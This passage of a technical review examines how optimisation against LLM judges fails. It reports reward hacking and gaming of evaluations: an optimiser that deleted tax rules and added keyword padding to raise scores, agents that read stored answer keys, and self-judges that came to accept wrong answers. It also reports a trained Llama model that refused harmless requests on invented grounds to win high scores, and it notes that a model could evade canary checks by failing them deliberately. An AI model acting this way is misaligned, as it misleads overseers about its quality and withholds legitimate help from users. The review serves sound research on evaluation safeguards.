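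For example, suppose the reference ratings of three repositories are 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.33. A program that always answers 3 is off by 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. The program has a lower error even though it can't tell the repositories apart, while the judge rated the best one highest. Checking whether better code got higher ratings would have revealed the problem.

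The parser needed to respond to errors differently, for example by stopping the run. Freezing it would not have helped, since it never changed. In another PROCTOR incident, a parser fault had the opposite effect. A revised prompt asked for a list instead of a single object, and the scoring script crashed on the new format even though the answers were correct. Depending on the setup, the run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0%, which caused a sound prompt to be rejected.

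In the next incident, a program that converted reviewers' feedback into reference labels marked a clause as compliant whenever the feedback lacked a particular string, even if the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement was labelled "compliant" although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

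In the third incident, the labels were fine, but the judge gave too much weight to certain keywords when it compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser instructed the agent to add a standard preamble full of those keywords to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve.

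In the last incident, agents in early runs on a suite of 47 contract cases could reach stored results that included the expected answers, and they scored 100%. Clean runs without that access scored 68.1%. Across six suites, the compromised runs all scored 100%, while the clean ones ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Wahi fixed this by running the agents in an isolated workspace with no file tools and no leftover results.

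### Six rounds of rewriting the judge's prompt

The code-quality judge was too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained passwords in its code and discarded every error silently, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi tried to correct such mistakes over six rounds on 54 repositories:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
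| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed the instructions but helped little. Round 6 left the rubric's wording unchanged but required the judge to write its explanation before the score. A language model writes from left to right, so a score written first cannot depend on the explanation after it. Wahi concludes that constraining how a judge responds works better than telling it what to value.

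That's plausible, but the evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to 25 matches out of 54 at the start, 23 in round 5 and 28 in round 6, from one run each. Round 6 had only three more matches than the original rubric, and only one of the changes was to the output order. The reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories also came from a model, which had been tuned to agree with engineers' ratings of the other 15.

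Judge calibration can overfit too. When Wahi tuned the judge on a subset of 15 repositories, exact agreement reached 80% on that subset, but only 51.9% on all 54 with the same prompt. Anyone who freezes a judge after tuning it should therefore measure its accuracy on items not used for tuning.

### Separated roles and mechanical checks

In PROCTOR's main loop, no single component can both propose a change and apply it. One iteration goes like this:

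1. An orchestrator, the only component with tools and lasting memory, runs the training cases and collects the failures.
2. A critic explains the failures. It may not write any prompt text.
3. An optimiser turns the explanation into a patch, a small set of edits to the prompt. It can't run tests or apply the patch.
4. The orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. It rejects a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five for an approved restructuring), tells the agent to use files or other outside tools, or breaks the prompt's required format.
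5. A language-model grader, the "Teacher", reads the patch and decides whether it is likely to work beyond the cases that prompted it. It looks for copied passages, for example, and for names that occur in only one case.
6. The orchestrator applies an approved patch, reruns the training cases and either keeps the patch or restores the old prompt.

The critic, optimiser and Teacher start each iteration without memory of earlier ones and receive only what the orchestrator sends them. This limits what they can exploit. It also leaves a readable record, because all lasting changes are in the prompt or the orchestrator's log.

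In symbols, let $M(p)$ be 1 if patch $p$ passes the mechanical checks and $T(p)$ be 1 if the Teacher approves it. With $S$ and $R$ again standing for the current prompt and the training pass rate, PROCTOR keeps the patch if and only if

$$M(p) = 1,\quad T(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

Running the mechanical checks first and the evaluation last also saves money. In a run with 100 cases, diagnosing the failures, writing the patch and grading it took about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), while the evaluation took about 45 million.

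The last condition guards against patches that look sensible but work badly, though it depends on $R$ being reliable. Deleting the tax rules raised the measured pass rate, and so did the keyword preamble. If such patches also satisfied the mechanical checks, only the Teacher, which is another language-model judge, could reject them. The rule also accepts ties, so edits with no measured benefit can accumulate in the prompt.

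The other gates also have weaknesses. The scan for instructions to use tools detects only the phrasings on its list. After a rejection, the optimiser gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may just be better at satisfying the Teacher. The optimiser's written instructions allowed four edits and three examples, more than the mechanical checks allowed, so a patch could follow the instructions and still fail the checks.

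Kim tested what happens when a judge's score alone decides which revision to keep. A Gemini model converted images of tables into HTML and revised each table seven times using a judge's comments. The judge saw the image and the output but not the correct table. Kim blocked access to the reference files during the loop and logged any attempt to open them (there were none). Kim then used the files to measure quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

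On 476 financial tables, choosing the output with the highest judge score, and the earliest in a tie, lowered quality by 0.006 compared with always keeping the first version. Choosing the truly best version of each table would have raised it by 0.019. On 272 tables from other documents, the judge's choice gained 0.007 out of a possible 0.026. When a revision had to outscore the current version by a set margin, no margin improved on the first version in both datasets. The experiment covers only one task and judges that scored without a reference answer, but it supports Wahi's case against letting the judge make the final choice.

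### A frozen holdout and canary cases

PROCTOR evaluates the whole suite once before optimisation begins, then splits it into training and held-out cases, with the same proportion of passes and failures in each part. The split stays fixed throughout the run. The critic, optimiser and Teacher never receive held-out cases, and the orchestrator reads only the overall held-out pass rate, not which cases failed or why. If the training pass rate rises in an iteration but the held-out rate doesn't, the system warns of overfitting.

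Most of the holdouts were too small to show much. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, and PROCTOR skips the holdout for suites of that size. Most of the others had four to eight held-out cases, so a real improvement could easily leave the pass rate unchanged and trigger the warning. On the largest suite, the training pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 cases and the held-out rate by 10.5 points on 19. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim of generalisation, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. A holdout of 19 also conflicts with the report's stated maximum of eight.

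*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used far more data for a similar task: 60 law-exam questions to generate prompt edits, 240 to choose among the edited prompts and 2,541 for the final test. Optimised prompts beat the original by 2.8 to 6.7 points on the test when the same judge did the scoring.

Testing on held-out questions doesn't reveal whether a prompt merely suits the judge, so Elganayni and colleagues also had a different judge score the answers. For one model, a prompt optimised against DeepSeek-V3 raised the score by 2.8 points with that judge and 1.0 with the other. Prompts optimised against the more lenient judge transferred better, raising scores from the stricter judge for all four models. However, both judges were language models and could share biases.

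A canary case is a test item that no run can pass without cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One of the 47 contract cases had a faulty reference answer that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The runs with access to stored answers passed it, which revealed the leak. PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result.

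Canaries take little work to add and can reveal a leak even when nobody knows how it happened. They do not detect tricks that raise the judge's score without access to the answers, such as the keyword preamble. A model could also escape detection by deliberately failing the canary, though Wahi has not seen this. It seems wise to keep canaries out of the training cases, because the critic would treat them as failures to fix.

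### The thirteen rejections

Over roughly fifty iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| The rubric became a placeholder | 1 |
| A run passed a canary case | 1 |

The six patches that lowered the pass rate had all passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher, and one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Measuring the result therefore caught more bad patches than inspecting the text did. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions did not match the mechanical limits. The placeholder probably does not belong on the list, because Wahi reports that the automatic selection rule promoted that prompt and a person found the mistake.

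The incidents are good evidence that these failures can happen. One case is enough to show that a parser that fills in missing scores can make an empty rubric win. The incidents give little indication of how common such failures are, because Wahi recorded whatever came up in one set of production systems, all built on a single family of models. Most results come from single runs on small suites, and outsiders cannot rerun the systems.

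The report also has no comparison run without the safeguards, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Wahi left the question of how well PROCTOR improves its agents to a separate paper.

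## How a fixed judge fails as the trained model changes

A self-training loop can fail even with a frozen judge, a sound parser and correct reference labels. The judge's accuracy depends on the outputs it scores as well as on its weights, and training changes those outputs. The trained model starts to produce outputs unlike those the judge was trained or tested on. It also produces more outputs that the judge scores too highly.

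A fixed judge can fail in two separate ways. It would lose accuracy on unfamiliar outputs even if the outputs changed at random, and selecting outputs by its scores favours the ones it overrates, even if the model never changes.

### Unfamiliar outputs

Reward models often learn from comparisons between outputs of an early copy of the trained model. These comparisons reveal little about outputs that the early copy would almost never write. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how this affects a reward model's accuracy. They modelled the text in the reward model's training data token by token, and counted an output as unsupported if it contained a token that this model ruled out at that point. They then paired outputs from a reinforcement-learning run with the initial model's answers to the same prompts,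 and checked whether the reward model ranked each pair correctly, using a stronger reward model's ranking as the correct one.

The reward model was right on 75.91% of pairs with supported outputs, about as often as on its ordinary test set. On pairs with unsupported outputs it was right 58.10% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported outputs were more common later in the run, when the trained model had also had longer to learn to exploit the reward model, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. But the supported outputs came from the same run, and the reward model was still accurate on those.

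Even unlimited comparisons of the early model's outputs would not fully solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that no reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so fitting one produces a compromise that works best on average for the outputs in the training data. The later model produces different outputs, which have a different best compromise.

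Ackermann and colleagues tested this without collecting new labels. They refitted the reward model on its old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current model was relatively likely to write. In a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, although part of that gain came from a simultaneous change to the KL penalty.

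A language model with a grading prompt has no such narrow training set, and it may grade unusual text more accurately. Its builder still has to test it on a sample of outputs, and the accuracy measured there may not hold for what the trained model writes five rounds later.

### Favouring the judge's errors

Now suppose that the model doesn't change at all, and a builder simply keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs. Treat the judge's score as true quality plus an error, with both averaging zero. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, an output with score $s$ has an expected quality of

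$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, and the other point is error in the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this formula to separate the two mechanisms. Under the formula's assumptions, the judge exaggerates every gain, but a higher score still goes with higher quality. If true quality starts to fall as the score rises, there must be another cause, which may be that the judge cannot assess the new outputs or that a few of its errors are very large.

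Real errors also tend to be more harmful than independent noise. Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then judge them without access to the unit tests. The judge–truth gap was 0.20 for a program picked at random and 0.588 for the program the judge scored highest among the 16. Picking the highest-scored program instead of a random one raised the share that passed the tests only from 0.27 to 0.29.

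Choosing among 16 candidate programs raised the judge's acceptance rate by about 40 percentage points but the pass rate by only about two. All the programs came from the same unchanged model, so drift did not cause this gap. The judge was accepting programs that were cleanly structured but behaved incorrectly, and a larger pool contained more of them.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains the best-known measurements of how true quality rises and then falls as a model is optimised against a fixed judge. Collecting enough human ratings to plot these curves would be expensive, so Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those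 labels, and then froze the smaller models to use as judges. They optimised a language model against each judge, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model only to track the results.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

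where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method and judge. The first term is the early improvement, and the second is a loss that eventually outgrows it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms.

Take an invented judge with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ under best-of-n selection. The gain is $d - 0.25d^2$, and its slope, $1 - 0.5d$, reaches zero at $d = 2$:

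| $d$ | KL divergence | Candidates per question | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The first few candidates provide most of the benefit. Increasing the number from 6 to 148 adds 0.25, and increasing it further to 22,000 loses that gain. Nobody is likely to sample 24 million answers to one question, so with this judge best-of-n would waste computing power long before it did serious damage.

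Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit. Each update builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Ordinary training can therefore take a run past its peak in true quality. Under the fitted formula, true quality falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the value of $d$ at the peak, compared with exactly twice for best-of-n.

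KL values are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score and to pass the peak. A builder who knows that best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 can't infer from that where a reinforcement-learning run against the same judge will peak.

Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. Judges of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger trained model gained less from the same judge because it started better, but its performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence and it exploited the judge to about the same extent.

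Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ mainly to selection of noise and $\beta$ mainly to unfamiliar outputs. This fits the normal-error formula, in which selection alone never lowers quality, but they didn't run an experiment that separates the two causes.

The formula for best-of-n is well tested, because the researchers chose it using data for up to 1,000 candidates and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold near the start. The gold model is also a stand-in for people. If it shares a bias with the judge, exploiting that bias will be measured as improvement.

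### Later tests of the curves

The same rise and fall in quality appears without reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. In runs that restrained this movement only loosely, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

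A DPO self-training loop updates the model using only judgments the judge has already made, but it can still train the model on them for too long.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the DPO results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the hump than for its exact shape. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO, so the hump isn't universal.

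How far a builder can safely optimise should also depend on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the judge has learned from $M$ comparisons, and the trained model may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. Then the gain in true quality is at most

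$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The second part of the limit arises because the best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ answers. Finding a much better answer therefore takes far more data. If we ignore $p$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the limit by only about 41%.

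To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used each judge to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, while $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The exact form is still uncertain because $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest judge.

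The theory explains a ceiling but not the fall after the peak, because the ideal judge in the proof makes the best possible use of its data. Optimising too hard against such a judge brings no benefit but does no harm. A language model with a grading prompt also has no obvious value of $M$, because it hasn't learned from a definite number of comparisons. Builders who use one as a judge can't calculate a safe stopping point from any of these formulas and have to measure it.

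### What a KL penalty does

In the reinforcement-learning runs of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Runs with and without the penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, but the penalised runs levelled off sooner. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the score from the judge but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

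Stopping early helps only if the run stops at the right point, and KL divergence is a poor guide to when to stop. It measures distance from the starting model and, as Dai and colleagues point out, does not reflect where the judge is accurate. A KL penalty that is too strong can also prevent the model from producing good outputs that the judge would have scored correctly.

The summarisation experiments of Ackermann and colleagues show signs of this. When they kept the original reward model but moved the penalty's reference point to the partly trained model, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. Their full method, which also refitted the reward model, reached 71.7%. These are single runs, but they suggest that about two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the model move further. The original reward model was still a useful guide there. Weakening the penalty also helped, though less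 than the full method.

The other weakness shows up when a judge makes a few enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score at almost no KL divergence, with no gain in quality. Suppose that the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$, and that the extreme scores are all mistakes:

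- One output in a million scores above 1,000. If the trained model writes such outputs 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08.
- One output in a trillion scores above a million. Writing those once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015.

In the second case, 99.999% of the outputs are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed. This isn't possible with normally distributed scores, because raising the average by 10 standard deviations would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

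*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes adding a chi-squared divergence to the penalty, which depends on the average ratio between the two models' probabilities, while KL divergence uses the average logarithm of that ratio. In both cases above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, so the penalty for rare, extreme outputs is no longer small.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have this problem. The scores that Starling 7B gave to text from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found one that scored about 1.9 points above the average, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points and required a KL divergence of about 13. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a weak enough penalty leads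 to high quality when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, though they doubt that real errors are independent.

A judge that scores from 0 to 1, or only accepts and rejects, can't make enormous errors, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure. The judge can still fail in the more ordinary way, by accepting a large share of wrong answers, which the model then learns to write more often. Zhou's loop failed this way, even though its DPO updates pulled the model towards the reference model at a common strength ($\beta = 0.1$).

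### Self-play with a hidden answer key

The main runs of Zhou's loop on grade-school maths used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as both the trained model and the judge. To get plenty of wrong answers to study, Zhou switched off the trained model's thinking mode and had it return only a final answer and a short trace. This held its accuracy near 20% on problems it could mostly solve with thinking on.

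The judge saw both the answer and the trace. After two rounds of training, Zhou checked the model's final answers against the hidden key on 1,319 test questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by exact match | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Share of all answers that the self-judge accepted | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Share of wrong answers that the self-judge accepted | 0.651 | 0.906 |
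| Share of wrong answers that the frozen base judge accepted | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The share of answers the self-judge marked correct rose from 72% to 94%, while four in five answers were still wrong. The judge–truth gap averaged 0.735 across three seeds. In a longer, five-round run, the acceptance rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat, so more training didn't correct the problem.

In the last row, a frozen copy of the original judge scored the answers, so only the answers had changed. Zhou measured this row on a smaller sample of 128 questions, so it isn't exactly comparable with the row above, but the rise is nearly as large. The 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar rise, from 0.60 to 0.89. The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest at the start, accepting 0.44 of the wrong answers, and the most permissive at the end, accepting 0.93.

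The frozen copy never supplied the reward in these runs, so the closest evidence on a judge that training doesn't change is an experiment in which Zhou trained the Qwen model against a Llama judge. That run ended with a gap of 0.40. Some of the gap was there from the start, since the Llama judge already accepted 48% of the original Qwen model's wrong answers. Using a different model as the judge reduced the problem but did not remove it.

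After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic, so a filter for long or badly formatted answers would have missed them. Judges that had no part in the training also accepted them, including a panel that had to be unanimous.

### Why some models were safe

For a model with accuracy $a$, the judge's acceptance rate minus the model's accuracy is $(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR}$. This gap reaches its maximum, $1-a$, when the judge accepts every answer.

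Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but with accuracy measured at the same moment as the gap it's just arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. It becomes a forecast if accuracy stays where it was before training. The more interesting question is how close a loop comes to the maximum:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Maximum gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
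|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B model, chain of thought | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

In the chain-of-thought run, the model could reason before answering, and it got most problems right. In the last row, it also got most questions right on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The judge accepted slightly fewer of those answers than were true.

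The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the small gap with chain of thought doesn't mean the judge was good. If the same loop moved on to harder problems, the judge would probably accept many of the new errors.

Because Zhou held accuracy down artificially, the size of the main result is weak evidence about ordinary use of the model on grade-school maths. The underlying weakness also appears without that restriction. On the coding problems, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model could reason freely, its accuracy was 0.301 and the gap was 0.275 before any training or selection. On hard competition maths, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.637 and a gap of only 0.086. The gap depends on how often the trained model is wrong, and a benchmark's reputation for difficulty is a poor guide to that.

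The judge's initial strictness also matters. A Llama model that trained on its own verdicts accepted only 13% of its wrong answers at the start, and its gap grew less than Qwen's. Zhou suggests multiplying the initial false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers to rank loops roughly by risk. A good starting score is not a guarantee, however, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge began strict and ended permissive.

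### Exact-match rewards and repeated runs

To test whether the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou ran DPO again on the same data with exact match as the reward. The judge–truth gap changed by less than 0.01, so DPO alone did not make the errors more convincing. With the judge's reward, acceptance had risen by 0.14 in the matching comparison.

Even the exact-match run, which rewarded only correct answers, raised accuracy by just 0.03. With reasoning suppressed and so little training, the model had little chance to learn the task under any reward. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a judge can be fooled while accuracy stays flat, but weaker evidence that the judge's errors prevent learning that would otherwise happen.

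Zhou then repeated the whole loop with Gemma-3-12B as both the trained model and the judge, using five random seeds. In three of them, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, the acceptance rate fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

A builder who ran this loop once would have had a two-in-five chance of seeing nothing wrong. Averaging the five runs would also have been misleading, because the average rise of about 0.09 doesn't match any of them. The inflated Gemma runs produced much longer outputs, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%, whereas Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter. Output length is therefore worth monitoring, but whether it rises or falls doesn't identify the problem.

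### A judge that answers first

Telling the judge to be more careful did not help much. Zhou's standard grading prompt already instructed the judge to solve the problem independently. A stronger version instructed it to work out the answer before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

Zhou then changed the procedure:

1. The judge receives the question and the model's answer, as before.
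2. It must write down an answer of its own before making any comparison.
3. The loop accepts the model's answer only if the two match.

The judge now accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, or about one in a sample of 128 questions, and its own answer was correct 97% of the time. A stricter version, in which the judge never sees the model's answer, accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones across all 1,319 test questions. A Llama judge improved in the same way, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers.

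The likely explanation is that a visible answer influences the judge's own working. Suppose instead that the judge solves the problem independently, with accuracy $s$ on the questions that the trained model got wrong. To accept a wrong answer, it must arrive at that same wrong answer, so

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - s.$$

The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 0.07. Its 0.719 under the stronger prompt was about ten times that, so when the judge was told to recompute the answer, its result still depended on the answer it was shown.

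The two procedures differ in more than whether the judge commits first, which Zhou describes as the only difference. Under the recompute prompt the judge gave the verdict, while under the new rule a mechanical comparison of answers decided it. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems without seeing the answer also had up to 2,048 tokens to reason with, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge. Some of the improvement may come from the mechanical comparison or, in those runs, from the extra reasoning. This uncertainty matters more for explaining the improvement than for advising builders, who can use all of these changes together.

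Zhou also used the strict judge, which solves each problem without seeing the trained model's answer, as the reward. With Qwen as the trained model, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds. With Gemma as the trained model and Qwen as the solver, the false-positive rate stayed below 1%. Accuracy didn't improve in either case, and it had barely improved with the exact-match reward either.

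This remedy needs a judge that can solve the task. In the coding experiment, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap on the best of 16 programs from 0.378 to 0.227. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. A judge that can solve the problems is in effect writing an answer key, so the loop can teach the trained model only what the judge can already do.

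A frozen solver gets about 7% of problems wrong, so the answer key will also contain mistakes, and on those problems the reward goes to answers that repeat them. Two rounds of training on 128 questions each are probably too few to show whether a model would learn those mistakes over a longer run.

The answers also have to be easy to match, as numbers are. Two programs can both be correct without sharing a line of code, so the judge has to compare them itself, and the limit of $1-s$ no longer applies. For essays or advice, there may be no single answer to commit to. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests before reading the output, but has not tried this.

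## Choosing and testing a judge before training

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only when the judge can solve the task and a program can compare the answers. For essays, advice and most open-ended requests, builders have to choose among judges that make mistakes. They usually compare each judge's verdicts with trusted labels on a fixed set of outputs and choose the judge that agrees best. This tests how well the judge grades outputs collected before training, but not how well it will grade outputs that training has selected for their high scores.

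An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that for every question 50% of a model's answers are correct, 48% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are bluffs. The judge accepts the correct answers, rejects the ordinary wrong ones, and gives bluffs its highest score. On a random sample its verdicts are right 98% of the time. Best-of-n selection picks a bluff whenever the candidates include one, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$, and picks a correct answer with probability $0.98^n - 0.48^n$:

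| Candidates per question | Selected answer is a bluff | Selected answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 27.4% |

The judge is very useful with four candidates but does more harm than good with 64, even though the 98% figure is the same in both cases.

### Similar agreement, different outcomes

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared agreement with what happened in training. The group, at Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores stood in for the truth, much as the earlier overoptimisation experiments had used a large reward model. The experiment had four stages:

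1. The gold judge scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9. The outputs came from a pool of other models and covered many kinds of instruction.
2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to return the score directly. Reasoning judges learned to write out the gold judge's reasoning before the score, and then had a round of GRPO that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.
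3. Each finished judge supplied the only reward for GRPO training of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha on 738 outputs. For numerical scores, this statistic is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same output and $D_e$ is the difference to be expected by chance. Multiplied by 100, it is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

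| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no copied reasoning | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | High scores |

The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but was much worse as a reward. Two of the reasoning judges differed in agreement by 0.05 points but led to opposite outcomes.

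Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. A larger training judge generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They added a KL penalty at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and the Llama model exploited the judge at every strength. They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each instruction. Rubrics raised an untuned judge's agreement score from 41.73 to 60.90 and the fine-tuned judge's by about two points. Models trained on the fine-tuned judge with rubrics still exploited it, although no other judge in the table has a higher agreement score.

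### High scores for useless outputs

The larger reasoning judges had solved the problem, as measured by the gold judge's scores. The trained models' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, on both training and held-out prompts.

The researchers then found that the Llama model trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests on invented grounds and assure the reader that refusing was correct. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. The gold judge gave these refusals high scores, even though its instructions already included a rule to mark down outputs crafted to win a high score. Several attempts to reword the instructions didn't help.

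The same model also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. In creative writing, it scored 89.6% against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%). It scored lower, at 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. The models that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not score as high on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to the difference in starting models.

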